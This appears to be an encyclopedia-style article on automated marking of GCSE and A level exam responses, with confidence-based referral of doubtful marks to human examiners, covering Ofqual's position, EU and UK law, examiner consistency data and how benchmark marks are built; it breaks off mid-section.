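# Automated marking of written exam responses with confidence-based referral to human examiners

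## How written exams are marked, and where a machine can take part

Automated marking with confidence-based referral divides the marking of written exams between software and human examiners. The software, called an automated marker, proposes a mark for each response (what one candidate wrote for one question) and attaches a confidence score, a numerical estimate of how likely the mark is to be right. Responses go to an examiner if the mark is doubtful or if a mistake would harm the candidate most. The rest keep the software's mark.

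Much of the appeal of machine marking comes from the volume of work. According to Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, more than 1.3 million students there sat GCSEs (usually taken at 16) and AS and A levels (usually taken by 18) in summer 2025. They produced over 17 million scripts, and the four exam boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them. According to Williamson's working paper for Ofqual, *Principles of AI use in marking*, the most common reason for using a machine is to save time, money and examiners.

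### One response in a human-marked exam

The exam board scans each candidate's script, which holds all of their responses, and typically splits it up by question. *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025), a guide for teachers, explains that one examiner then marks many candidates' answers to the same question, without knowing who wrote them or at which school. Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory* cites a 2014 Ofqual study which found that marking single questions can reduce the "halo effect", where an examiner who has just read a candidate's excellent answer to one question may be kinder to their next.

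The examiner works from a mark scheme, which sets out what earns credit. Some mark schemes give a single correct answer. Points-based schemes list things worth a mark each, and the examiner counts how many the response contains. Levels-based schemes describe several levels of quality, and the examiner chooses the level that fits best, then a mark within its range. The half page on the revolt would probably have a levels-based scheme.

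Examiners have to learn to apply the mark scheme in the same way, through a process called standardisation. Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014) gives the fullest account, but its figures are old because it is based on visits and interviews in 2013. Senior examiners first meet to mark a selection of real responses, agree the right mark for each (the benchmark mark), and amend the mark scheme if the responses show a need for changes. The other examiners practise on some of these responses and then mark a further test batch, usually five to ten scripts. A team leader either clears them to start or asks them to mark another batch.

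Exam boards continue to check examiners during live marking. On screen, they mainly use seeds, which are responses with a benchmark mark that the system adds to an examiner's queue at random and without notice. In 2013, about one item in twenty was a seed. The examiner's mark had to fall within a set tolerance of the benchmark. Many boards capped the tolerance at 6 per cent, and in maths it could be zero. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), examiners whose marks on seeds are too far from the benchmark may now have to stop and retrain, and the board may review marks they have already given.

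Seeds test the examiner but give no direct information about the half page on the revolt, which one person will probably mark without anyone checking it. In 2013, however, two boards double-marked 5 to 10 per cent of items in some of the more subjective subjects, and a senior examiner decided the mark when the two marks were too far apart. Boards could also adjust all of an examiner's marks. If someone marking on paper was consistently two marks too generous, the board took two marks off every script that person had marked.

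Such corrections are a form of moderation, in the broad sense of checking and adjusting marks so that all markers apply the same standard. English exam boards use the word more narrowly, for coursework marked by teachers. The board checks a sample and adjusts the marks if a school has been too strict or too generous.

Exam boards convert marks into grades only after this. A grade boundary is the lowest total mark that earns a given grade. To set it, boards compare data on this year's candidates with data on earlier ones, and senior examiners then read scripts at and around the likely boundaries alongside last year's boundary scripts. They need marked scripts to do this, so the exact boundaries are unknown during most of the marking, which makes it hard for a system to identify borderline cases to send to an examiner.

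A school that suspects a mistake can ask for a review of marking. A reviewer checks the original examiner's marking task by task, and the board corrects any errors, whether that raises or lowers the mark. If the school is still dissatisfied, it can appeal to the board and then, as a final stage, go to the regulator, according to Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025). Of all grades in summer 2025, schools and candidates challenged 4.6 per cent and boards changed 1.1 per cent, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). Schools choose which grades to challenge, so the 1.1 per cent is not an error rate for marking as a whole. At GCSE they most often challenged a grade 3, one below the grade 4 that many courses and employers ask for.

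### Why examiners differ

Some questions have a right mark. If the answer is "oxygen" and the candidate wrote "oxygen", an examiner who gives no marks has made a mistake. For the half page on the revolt, two experienced examiners can both apply the scheme properly and still differ by a mark or two. One can treat the most senior examiner's mark as definitive, but Williamson points out that it has a different status from an objectively correct mark, and prefers to speak of "agreement" with it rather than "accuracy".

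Part of the explanation is how examiners read. Research by Suto and Greatorex, summarised by Williamson, identified four strategies. Matching means comparing the answer line with the expected answer, and scanning means searching the response for a particular element. Evaluating means weighing up meaning, structure, accuracy and logic. Examiners use scrutinising when a response is long or unexpected and fits the mark scheme badly. Evaluating and scrutinising both draw on subject knowledge and past experience of marking or teaching, which differ between examiners.

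Longer and freer tasks lead examiners to use the slower strategies. These tasks also produce a wider range of responses, including some that the mark scheme's writers did not foresee. An examiner must place a response with a strong argument but little evidence in the single level that fits it best, and two responses to a 40-mark question can get the same total with quite different mixtures of strengths. Exam boards in England almost never trial or reuse questions, so each paper's mark scheme is new to its examiners.

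The chance that a candidate's grade on a single paper is the definitive one differs greatly between subjects. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reported older Ofqual data in which it was just over 62 per cent in history and more than 85 per cent in physics. Ofqual replied that single papers do not show whether overall grades are inaccurate, which is fair, but the gap between subjects remains.

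This gap barely shows in review statistics. Ofqual found that in summer 2025 the average change to a reviewed GCSE mark was 0.7 marks in English language and 0.6 in maths. This is probably because reviewers look for errors and leave defensible judgements alone. If so, the number of successful reviews is a poor measure of how much examiners disagree.

Inconsistent human marking also limits what automated markers can learn and what anyone can prove about them, because developers train most of them on examiners' marks and test nearly all of them against such marks.

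### Four kinds of automated marker

Software has marked essays in large tests such as the GRE and TOEFL for years. Research on automated marking developed in two branches, one for answers of up to two or three sentences, marked for content, and the other for essays, typically of about 300 words, scored for the quality of the writing. A history essay fits neither branch well because it is longer than both and is marked for content.

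The simplest programs follow fixed rules, such as giving one mark for "oxygen" or any misspelling of it that the principal examiner allows. Ofqual does not count marking as AI if it follows rules set by human experts. Beyond these programs, Williamson distinguishes four kinds of automated marker.

A feature-based engine measures properties of the text chosen by its designers, such as length or complexity of vocabulary, and may use more than a thousand of them. A statistical model learns from human-marked responses how much weight to give each property, then combines the weighted properties into a mark. The same text always gets the same mark, and an expert can trace how the engine reached it. Designers can be tempted to use length because it may predict examiners' marks well, even where the mark scheme gives no credit for it.

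A neural network trained on marked responses learns its own features. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, possibly millions of them, until its output is close to the examiners' marks. Once trained, the network gives the same text the same mark every time, but even its builders cannot readily say which properties of a response earned that mark.

The third kind starts from a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict words from a huge body of general text. Developers then train it further on marked responses ("fine-tuning") to give each new response one of the available marks. Williamson says the same response will "not necessarily" get the same mark every time, though a fine-tuned model is more consistent than a prompted one.

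A prompted general model gets no training on marked responses. It receives the mark scheme, the candidate's response and perhaps a few marked examples, and generates a mark as text. This suits exams whose questions are new each year, because no marked responses exist in advance. It is also the least repeatable method. The same response can get different marks on two runs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero, and the provider may update the model without notice.

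A repeatable engine, one that always gives identical text the same mark, may still mark two equally good responses differently because of their wording, and it will repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct mark. A board has to find out for its own questions and candidates how well any of the four agrees with examiners.

### The referral pipeline

Referral adds a series of steps to the marking process, whichever kind of marker a board uses. Ofqual's current rules do not allow AI to be the sole or primary marker, so the full sequence is still only a design for GCSEs and A levels.

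1. Capture the response as digital text. Typed responses need little work, but someone or something has to transcribe handwriting. Williamson warns that recognition software built on language models can "correct" what it takes for an error, and so hand the candidate a right answer that is not on the page.
2. Check that the response is suitable for machine marking. Blank pages, irrelevant text, copied-out questions and attempts to trick the software should go straight to an examiner. This usually takes a separate program, according to IELTS, the English-language test.
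3. Mark it. The automated marker proposes a mark.
4. Estimate confidence. A language model's built-in probabilities concern which word is likely to come next, which is a different matter from whether the mark is right, so this step needs its own method.
5. Accept or refer. If the confidence score is below a set threshold, the response goes to an examiner. Other rules can refer it whatever the score, for instance when the candidate's total is close to where a grade boundary will probably fall.
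6. Have an examiner mark the referred response, either blind or with the machine's mark in view.
7. Combine the marks. A rule fixed in advance determines whether the examiner's mark replaces the machine's, whether the two are averaged, and when a wide gap calls for a second examiner.
8. Release the result, once the board has added up the marks and set the grade boundaries.
9. Record what happened at every step, including the version of the software and the reason for any referral, so that a reviewer can later reconstruct the mark.

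Parts of confidence-based referral already exist in human marking. A senior examiner who settles a disagreement between two colleagues is handling a referral. According to Ofqual, when three boards made their final checks on examiners whose marking was in doubt in 2013, they started with the scripts just below a grade boundary, because those candidates stood to lose most from an error. A confidence score adds a way to flag individual responses for review, since seeds and sampling mainly flag examiners.

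Williamson sees a risk to fairness in this arrangement. Unless the question has an objectively right answer, candidates on either side of the threshold are in practice marked against slightly different criteria. Human marking has a milder version of this problem because different examiners mark different candidates, but standardisation is meant to hold examiners to one standard. A board that uses referral would need evidence that the machine and the examiners also mark to the same standard.

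### Declining to decide

The accept-or-refer step is a form of selective prediction, a machine learning method in which a system may decline to decide. A selective marker's mark stands only when its confidence is high enough, and other responses go to a human examiner, whereas an ordinary automated marker's mark stands for every response.

In an invented example, an automated marker marks 1,000 responses to a four-mark question and gets 120 wrong, judged against benchmark marks. The board sets a confidence threshold that accepts 700 responses and refers 300 to examiners, so coverage, the share accepted without referral, is 70 per cent. Of the 120 errors, 28 are among the accepted marks and 92 are among the referred responses. Referral has therefore lowered the error rate in the accepted marks from 12 per cent to 4 per cent without any change to the marker.

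The whole gain comes from the confidence scores. If the 300 referred responses had been chosen at random, about 84 of the 700 accepted marks would have been wrong, instead of 28. A higher threshold would probably catch some of those 28 errors, but it would also give examiners more work. Examiners will not mark every referred response correctly either. Because the 28 errors were not flagged, no examiner will see them unless the board also checks a sample of the accepted marks.

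## What role the machine may be given

An exam board has to decide how it will use the machine's mark before it chooses or tests any software. The same automated marker could set a candidate's mark outright or only prompt a senior examiner to recheck a colleague's marking. Williamson reports a consensus among specialists in automated scoring that the burden of proof rises with the stakes of the exam and the machine's share of the final mark.

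The board is responsible for the mark in every design because it awards the qualification. The designs differ in whether an examiner is also responsible for the mark, and in how much examiners still have to read. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 responses and 70 per cent coverage.

| Design | Whose judgement sets the mark | Examiner readings | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole marker | The machine's | None, apart from any sample the board checks | The most, since every mark depends on the machine |
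| First marker with referral | The machine's for accepted responses, an examiner's for the rest | 300, plus any sample | Nearly as much, plus proof that the confidence scores find the errors |
| Second marker beside an examiner | Both | 1,000, plus extra readings where the two disagree | Less, since an examiner has read everything |
| Quality check on examiners | An examiner's | 1,000, plus re-marking of flagged responses | The least, since a false alarm costs time and no marks |
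| Human and machine comparisons of pairs | Both, pooled | About 2,000 quick ones in the example below | Proof that the machine prefers the same scripts as people do |

### Marking alone, or with referral

Using the machine as the sole marker saves the most labour, but Williamson notes that specialists have not agreed what evidence would be enough to justify it. Checking a sample of the machine's marks does not resolve this. If an examiner checks 50 of 1,000 marks and finds one that nobody can explain, the board cannot tell how many of the other 950 have the same fault. Williamson asks whether the board would then have to re-mark them all.

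Few of the studies Williamson reviews support this use. In 2024 Casabianca and colleagues examined the whole case for scoring a high-stakes writing test with GPT-4. They found the evidence too weak to justify reporting the scores unless the board combined them with human ratings or with marks from an older engine. Language models have improved much since then, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately a current model would mark, but a board would still need evidence from its own exam.

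Referral cuts the examiners' reading to 300 responses in the example, but the net saving depends on how many candidates sit the exam. Schneider and colleagues recommend testing an automated marker on every exam's own questions, because accuracy on old questions is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. This test requires examiners to mark some of the new responses before the machine does. If a board needs 500 marked responses for each question, that is 0.5% of the responses from 100,000 candidates but more than 60% of those from 800.

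With referral, the board also needs to monitor whether the confidence scores identify inaccurate marks equally well for different groups of candidates. If they do not, more of the machine's errors will go uncorrected for one group than for another.

### Working beside examiners

Most responses in English exams are marked by one examiner, so using a machine as a second marker usually saves no labour, but it does give the board a cheap form of double marking. A board can save labour this way only if it already pays two people to read each response and the machine replaces one of them.

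The board can combine the two marks in several ways. If an examiner gives an essay 14 out of 20 and the machine gives it 18, the board might average them to 16. It might feed the examiner's mark into a formula together with the machine's measurements of the text. Or it might send the essay to another examiner because the gap is too wide. In every case, the examiner should mark without seeing the machine's mark, since people tend to drift towards a number they have already seen. Williamson is wary of having an examiner review every machine mark, because this saves nothing and reviewers may simply approve the mark in front of them, but it would produce useful research data.

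In a quality check, the machine's mark never counts. The candidate above keeps the 14 unless an examiner looks again and changes it. Seeds test only a small share of an examiner's marks, whereas software can compare its own marks with all of them. After a run of large gaps, the examiner can be sent back for more training. However, a machine that learned from examiners' marks will probably repeat their common mistakes and so fail to flag them.

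A board could also divide the mark scheme, for example by having the machine mark spelling and grammar and the examiner mark the argument. Williamson warns of double-crediting, where the machine and the examiner both reward the same quality.

### Comparing scripts in pairs

No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, has teachers compare scripts instead of marking them. Each teacher sees two scripts side by side and picks the better one. A statistical model then uses many teachers' choices to place all the scripts on one scale. The company now lets schools assign a share of the comparisons to a large language model.

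The usual model for this kind of data, known as Bradley-Terry, gives each script a quality value. If script A has value a and script B has value b, the chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

Two equal scripts each win a comparison half the time. A script one unit better wins about 73 per cent of the time, and one two units better wins about 88 per cent. The software finds the values that best fit all the choices, and the board must then convert those values into marks or grades.

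Suppose 1,000 scripts go through 10,000 comparisons, so that each script appears 20 times on average. If people make 1,000 of the comparisons and the machine makes the rest, people see each script about twice and do a tenth of the work of comparing everything by hand. The saving over ordinary marking is less clear, because 1,000 comparisons involve 2,000 readings. The school saves time only if a reading takes, on average, less than half as long as marking a script.

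However, the blend lets a person see every script while the machine does most of the marking, which referral does not. The school has to choose the human pairs so that they cover every script, because about 135 of the 1,000 scripts would never reach a person if it drew the pairs at random.

Having examiners compare scripts is also a weaker safeguard than having them mark each one. If the language model consistently favours long scripts, its 18 or so judgements on each script will outweigh the two human ones. The human judgements can reveal the bias, especially if people and the model judge some of the same pairs, but they are too few to cancel it. Nobody can tell candidates which line of the mark scheme they lost a mark on, because nobody applied the scheme line by line. Comparison therefore seems better suited to judging the overall quality of a piece of writing than to marking a points-based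 science question.

### Ofqual's position

Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations (the exam boards and other bodies that award qualifications) in September 2023 to say that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons in a policy paper the following April: its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and, as a precaution, it would not accept the risk of bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency making marking unfair.

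The first ground depends partly on Ofqual's definition of an "assessor", which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway, an awarding organisation, concludes that software cannot be an assessor. Good enough evidence could answer the worries about bias and inaccuracy, but more accurate software would still not be a person, so Ofqual would have to change the rule or read it differently for software to qualify.

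In January 2026 Ofqual published Williamson's working paper and a summary of its own position. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as promising for checking human marking and training markers but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Williamson is more open to machine marking in the longer term, and accepts that there are principled arguments for using it in high-stakes exams if the safeguards are right. The evidence to support its use would have to come from the particular qualification. English-language tests can spread the cost of gathering that evidence over many sittings more easily than GCSEs can, because they repeatedly set similar tasks to similar candidates.

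Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy on 16 July 2026, after a request from three secretaries of state. Its stated aims now include enabling "safe AI driven innovation and growth" and keeping regulation proportionate, as well as managing risks. The tone is warmer, but Ofqual's announcement said its regulatory approach "remains the same", as relayed in the British Association of Teachers of the Deaf's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The ban on sole marking by AI therefore appears to stand. *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment*, published by RM, which is adding AI marking to its assessment platform, supports that reading. It reports that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

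### Does first marking with referral comply?

In the running example, 700 of the 1,000 responses are not read by any examiner. Whether that makes the machine a "sole marker" depends on what one counts.

The design fails if one counts responses, because the machine alone determined the mark on each of the 700 and no person reviewed it. Setting the threshold and writing the mark scheme involve human judgement, but not about what a particular candidate wrote.

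The design might pass if the ban applies to each candidate's overall mark rather than to each response. Williamson describes the ban as covering AI as the sole mechanism for determining "a student's mark", and a student's mark on a paper adds up the marks for many responses. If the machine's mark is accepted for 70 per cent of responses and referrals are independent, fewer than one candidate in 1,000 would have every response marked by machine alone on a paper with 20 questions. On a paper with three essays, about one in three would. This reading would make a rule about human judgement depend on the number of questions, which is odd and counts against it.

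One sentence in Williamson's paper goes further and rules out AI as a "sole or primary marker", which would surely cover a machine that decides 70 per cent of the marks. But elsewhere the paper refers only to sole use, as did the 2024 policy, and a working paper is not binding. Williamson also does not say how much human involvement would be enough, or whether experts who monitor only the statistics of machine marking would count as reviewing it.

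So the published position leaves the matter unclear, and a cautious board would assume that first marking with referral does not comply for GCSEs and A levels. The board can ask Ofqual to clarify. Ofqual's *Regulatory efficiency report 2026* (2026) describes an innovation service that clarifies requirements for organisations with new assessment ideas, and a new "Principles Condition", a rule meant to give clarity in novel or ambiguous cases. Ofqual has also asked awarding organisations whether its regulation hinders innovative uses of AI.

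A machine that only checks examiners' marking raises none of these difficulties, since a person still gives every mark. Using the machine as a second marker should not raise them either, provided that the examiner's mark has a substantial effect on the final result.

### How fast to move

The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include technology companies and awarding organisations, wants the sector to move faster on AI. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that human examiners tire, drift and disagree, which is why exam boards already use standardisation and checks. The association therefore thinks the sector should ask whether AI makes marking more accurate, consistent and fair when used within such a process, rather than whether AI is perfect. It cites a project that achieved more than 91 per cent agreement with benchmark marks and had humans review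 low-confidence responses.

That is the right comparison for accuracy, but Ofqual's objections are partly about other things. In *Ofqual boss*, its chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), argues that even a technically perfect system would fail if people could not understand it or see who was responsible for mistakes. Students expect trained examiners to judge their work, and they must be able to challenge the result. Bauckham told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run after AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

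Bauckham also cites a study by Johnson and Zhang in which an AI scorer appeared to treat racial and ethnic groups differently. Johnson and Zhang tested GPT-4o in 2024 with no example essays in the prompt, so the finding may not hold for a newer or better-prepared system, but it gives a board good reason to test for such differences.

Some philosophers support the association's position on transparency. Zerilli and colleagues argue that human decisions are opaque too, and that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. Maclure, as summarised by Williamson, replies that this compares the wrong things, because a single judge may be biased or inscrutable but courts have procedures designed to limit the damage. Examiners have similar safeguards, since they work under team leaders and their marking is checked through seeded responses and reviews.

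Maclure's reply is a fair defence of present arrangements, but a board could build comparable checks around a machine. Some would be easier to run, since software can mark as many benchmark responses as the board wants. Explaining an individual mark would still be hard because, as Williamson notes, the reasons a language model gives for its mark may not match the process that produced it.

Many examiners are practising teachers who take what they learn back to the classroom. If machines did most of the marking, fewer teachers would gain that experience over time, and Williamson warns that the exam system would have less expertise to draw on when something went wrong. This would directly affect a referral system, because it sends examiners the responses that are hardest for the machine to mark.

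### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 permits automated marking but classes it as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" at all levels of education. The Act can also apply to organisations outside the EU if people inside it use the system's output, so an English exam board with candidates in Spain may not be exempt.

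Adding referral does not change the system's risk class, because the machine still evaluates the candidate's work. A system used only to check the quality of human marking might be exempt. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that look for departures from earlier patterns of human decisions without replacing the human assessment. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has strayed from their usual grading pattern. However, the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and a tool that rates individual examiners may do that.

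Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These rules don't require a person to check every mark. The Act requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent requirement for exams. First marking with referral therefore looks lawful in the EU if the oversight is real, even though examiners don't read most responses.

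These duties, which also include record-keeping, were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including exam marking. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) also gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

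### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that need such a decision and for decisions that a law authorises. The preamble adds that such decisions should not concern children, which matters for an exam that most candidates take at 16.

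The UK loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally lets organisations make significant decisions by automated means, with tighter limits where the data are sensitive, such as health data. Organisations must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it, so a thousand results would still count as solely automated if a manager approved them all with one click.

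One mark on one question rarely has a significant effect, but a grade can decide whether someone gets a college place. A 2023 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice weakens an argument a board might make, that people have a part in every grade because they set the grade boundaries. In that case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score automatically can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a total made up entirely of machine marks could be the decision, and the grade boundaries would only convert it into a letter or number.

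Candidates with some examiner-marked responses are in a better position, though one human mark out of 20 may not count as meaningful human involvement in the total. The safest course is to treat any result that rests mainly on machine marks as automated, and to offer the candidate a fresh marking by a person. Running the script through the same software again would not meet that duty.

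## Establishing the benchmark marks

To measure how accurately a machine marks, a board has to choose a few hundred responses per question and give each a trustworthy benchmark mark to compare with the machine's. English exam boards already give such a mark, called the "definitive mark", to their seeds, the responses they use to check examiners. But a sample chosen to check examiners can give a misleading estimate of a machine's accuracy.

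### Whose mark to use

The table compares four kinds of benchmark mark for an invented sample of 500 responses. In this sample, two examiners differ by more than the board's tolerance on 30 per cent of responses.

| Benchmark mark | How the board makes it | Readings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner's mark | One examiner marks each response, or the board reuses the live mark | 500, or none | Contains all of that examiner's error |
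| Average of two blind marks | Two examiners mark separately | 1,000 | One bad slip still moves the average |
| Adjudicated mark | As above, but a senior examiner settles the wide gaps | 1,150 | Nobody looks again if both examiners make the same mistake |
| Senior panel's definitive mark | Three senior examiners mark, then discuss and agree | 1,500, plus meetings | Few people can do it, and the most senior may simply prevail |

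A second blind mark is usually worth paying for. *Review of double marking research* (2014) describes an experiment by Wood and Quinn in which ten examiners marked 100 English language scripts. Moving from one mark to two brought a "very considerable reduction in inconsistency". Later work by Kim and Wilson found that adding examiners beyond two made little difference. However, averaging the marks may produce a mark that no examiner would defend. If one examiner gives 14 because the argument is thin and another gives 18 because it is original, the average is 16, which neither thinks the essay is worth.

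Adjudication deals with such cases. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) had 32 examiners re-mark scripts from three exam papers under different procedures, then compared the results with an estimated "true score", the average of several independent blind marks. Two blind marks, with the examiners discussing any difference until they agreed, came closest. A single blind re-mark, which can fix an old mistake but introduce a new one, did worse than a review in which the examiner could see the original marks. This happened even though the true score was an average of single blind marks, which should have favoured the blind re-mark if anything.

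A senior panel has the most authority because the principal examiner, who leads the marking of a paper, sets its standard, but that person's marks are not necessarily the most accurate. Using seeds from 724 papers, Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, compared how well definitive marks and the average mark from at least five assistant examiners predicted candidates' results in their other exams. In science and maths, the two did almost equally well, with correlations of 0.788 for the definitive marks and 0.793 for the averages. The gap was wider in a group made up largely of essay subjects, at 0.744 against 0.771. However, other exam results are only a rough guide to what a history essay deserves. An average of many marks also has an advantage over a single mark, so the finding supports pooling marks more than it supports junior examiners.

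One examiner's standard can also differ noticeably from everyone else's. In *Marking consistency studies* (Holmes, Morin and colleagues, 2018), up to eight examiners marked the same 100 scripts for each of 23 papers. On one AS history paper, the other five examiners' marks were higher than the principal examiner's by an average of 11 per cent of the available marks, or between five and six marks on a 50-mark paper. A machine that matched those five would have looked far too generous against a benchmark set by the principal examiner alone. The principal examiners marked the scripts about eight months after the live exam, so their own standard may have slipped.

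Discussion does not always correct for this. For *A study of hard-to-mark responses* (2018), Morin, Black and colleagues sat in on meetings where senior examiners discussed disputed marks. The biology examiners argued fairly freely with the principal examiner, but the English language examiners were often reluctant to reveal that they had given a different mark unless it was close to the principal examiner's. Panel members should therefore record their marks before the meeting, and the board should keep those records. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018) reports that boards have no formal record of who set the definitive mark for each seed.

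For most exams, adjudicated marks probably offer the best value. A board could also have a panel mark a smaller set of responses to check that the adjudicated marks match the official standard.

### Blind to the machine and new to it

In a 1979 study that Ofqual summarises, Murphy measured how much seeing the original mark influences examiners. Senior examiners re-marked 100 scripts with the original marks showing and 100 without. With the marks hidden, the correlation between old and new marks was 0.87 rather than 0.94, and the average difference was 5.51 marks rather than 2.74. If the people making the benchmark can see the machine's marks, the machine will look more accurate than it is.

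The machine's marks can also influence the benchmark indirectly. Suppose the board finds 60 responses where the machine and the benchmark differ, and asks a senior examiner to review those 60. Some benchmark marks will change to match the machine's, and agreement will rise. The review can't lower agreement, because it leaves out responses where the machine and the benchmark agreed on a wrong mark. Any such review must therefore include a random sample of the responses where the two agreed.

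The benchmark responses must also be new to the machine. A model that has trained on a response may reproduce its mark without being able to mark a similar one. The benchmark must also exclude the examples in a language model's prompt and any responses the developers used to choose between versions or set the referral threshold. It is safest to divide the responses by candidate, so that no one's work appears in both the training material and the benchmark, and to have different examiners mark each. Rhead and colleagues warn of the same problem with examiners, some of whom may remember a seed they have met before, which makes marking look more consistent than it is.

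### Choosing the responses

In the running example, the machine got 120 of 1,000 marks wrong. Suppose 800 of those responses are straightforward and 200 are difficult, and the machine marks 95 per cent of the straightforward ones and 60 per cent of the difficult ones correctly. Its true accuracy is 88 per cent, but a board would report 95 per cent if it tested the machine only on typical responses, or 60 per cent if it tested only on difficult ones.

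Seeds tend to be typical responses, because boards want responses with a clear mark. Holmes and colleagues compared scripts drawn largely at random with seeds from the same 15 papers. The spread of examiners' differences from the senior mark was 7.1 per cent of the available marks on the random scripts and 5.2 per cent on the seeds. Easier responses probably explain part of the gap, though the examiners in the study also knew that their marks would not affect any candidate's result. Scripts that schools have sent for review, by contrast, tend to be harder to mark. Morin and colleagues used them because they were likely to be hard to mark, and warn that they do not represent exam scripts in general.

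A random sample avoids both problems but may contain too few of the responses that matter most. In the example, about 100 of 500 randomly chosen responses would be difficult, so the board could estimate the machine's accuracy on them only to within about ten percentage points either way. The board could instead take 250 difficult responses and 250 others, which would narrow that margin to about six points. The raw accuracy would then be 77.5 per cent, which is too low because difficult responses are over-represented. Weighting the two results by their real shares (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60) gives the correct figure of 88 per cent. The board has to sort the responses by features such as length, live mark or an unusual approach, before it sees how the examiners or the machine marked them in the test. Dropping responses because the benchmark examiners disagreed about them would remove many of the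 hardest.

The sample also has to cover:

- **The whole mark range.** If the benchmark responses to a ten-mark question all earned between 3 and 7, the test says nothing about blank-looking answers or brilliant ones. Rhead and colleagues recommend including responses that earned zero and full marks.
- **Every question, including optional ones.** In one paper they studied, examiners marked one optional question 2.5 marks too severely on average and its alternative 1.2 marks too leniently. A combined figure would have hidden most of that.
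- **All groups of candidates.** A group that makes up 2 per cent of the entry would supply about ten of 500 random responses, too few to show whether the machine treats it differently. The board needs to sample such groups more heavily and then weight the results.

The sample should also include candidates who use a scribe or run on to extra pages. Holmes and colleagues left most of them out for practical reasons, but a system that will mark such scripts must be tested on them. Candidates in a trial usually expect a human reader, and Williamson cites a warning that they may write differently once they know a machine will mark them. A board should therefore refresh its benchmark after the system goes live.

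### How consistent examiners are

The fullest figures for England come from Rhead and colleagues, who analysed 16.4 million pairs of marks, nearly all from seeds and mostly from the 2017 exams. For each question, they calculated how far examiners' marks were from the definitive mark. They then added up the variation across a paper to work out the chance that a candidate's grade would match the one the definitive marks would give. The table shows the average chance for a single paper, calculated from thresholds they set 0.05 below each subject's average.

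| Subject | Chance of definitive grade | Subject | Chance of definitive grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88% | Religious studies | 62% |
| Chemistry | 86% | Geography | 60% |
| Physics | 81% | Economics | 58% |
| Biology | 79% | Sociology | 57% |
| Spanish | 78% | English language | 52% |
| German | 78% | English literature | 51% |
| French | 74% | Business studies | 51% |
| Computer science | 66% | History | 51% |
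| Physical education | 65% | English language and literature | 45% |
| Psychology | 64% | | |

Candidates are more likely to receive the definitive grade for a whole qualification than for a single paper, because errors on different papers partly cancel out. For whole qualifications, the chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 96 per cent in mathematics to 52 per cent in English language and literature. Sherwood, in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, read values of about 74 per cent for economics and 56 per cent for history from Ofqual's chart. In every qualification, more than 95 per cent of candidates could expect the definitive grade or one next to it.

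Much of the difference between subjects comes from the size of the questions. Benton's rule of thumb, based on Ofqual data, is that the standard deviation of examiners' differences is about 12 per cent of a question's maximum mark. A 60-mark paper would then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 marks if its questions were worth 10, 20 and 30 marks, and about 0.9 if it had sixty one-mark questions.

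The chance of receiving the definitive grade also depends on how wide the grades are. If the standard deviation of the marking on a paper is three marks and each grade spans ten, a candidate in the middle of a grade has about a 90 per cent chance of the definitive grade. If each grade spans only six marks, the chance falls to 68 per cent, even though the marking is the same. A machine's score on this measure therefore means little without examiners' marks on the same paper for comparison.

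Sherwood's weighted average across subjects is about 75 per cent, and he concludes that one grade in four is "wrong". "Wrong" is too strong, because some responses have more than one defensible mark. But a different examiner would often have given a different grade, which matters to a candidate who misses a college place. The true disagreement could be even larger, because seeds tend to be easier to mark.

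Newer figures of this kind are hard to find. According to Sherwood's *Exam marking consistency*, Ofqual has published the chance of a definitive grade by subject only once, in November 2018. In a letter deposited in Parliament, Ofqual still cites its published consistency research to argue that marking is generally good. NZQA, New Zealand's exam authority, gives more recent rates in its *Official Information Act Request* (2025). Human markers agreed 87 per cent of the time in checks on external exams and 75 per cent in moderation of schools' marking, but these rates cover different assessments.

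### The limit set by examiner error

Inconsistent examiners put a ceiling on how well any machine can appear to perform. The standard way to show this is classical test theory, which Meadows and Billington set out in their review of research on marking reliability. It treats an observed mark X as the sum of a true mark T and an error E:

X = T + E
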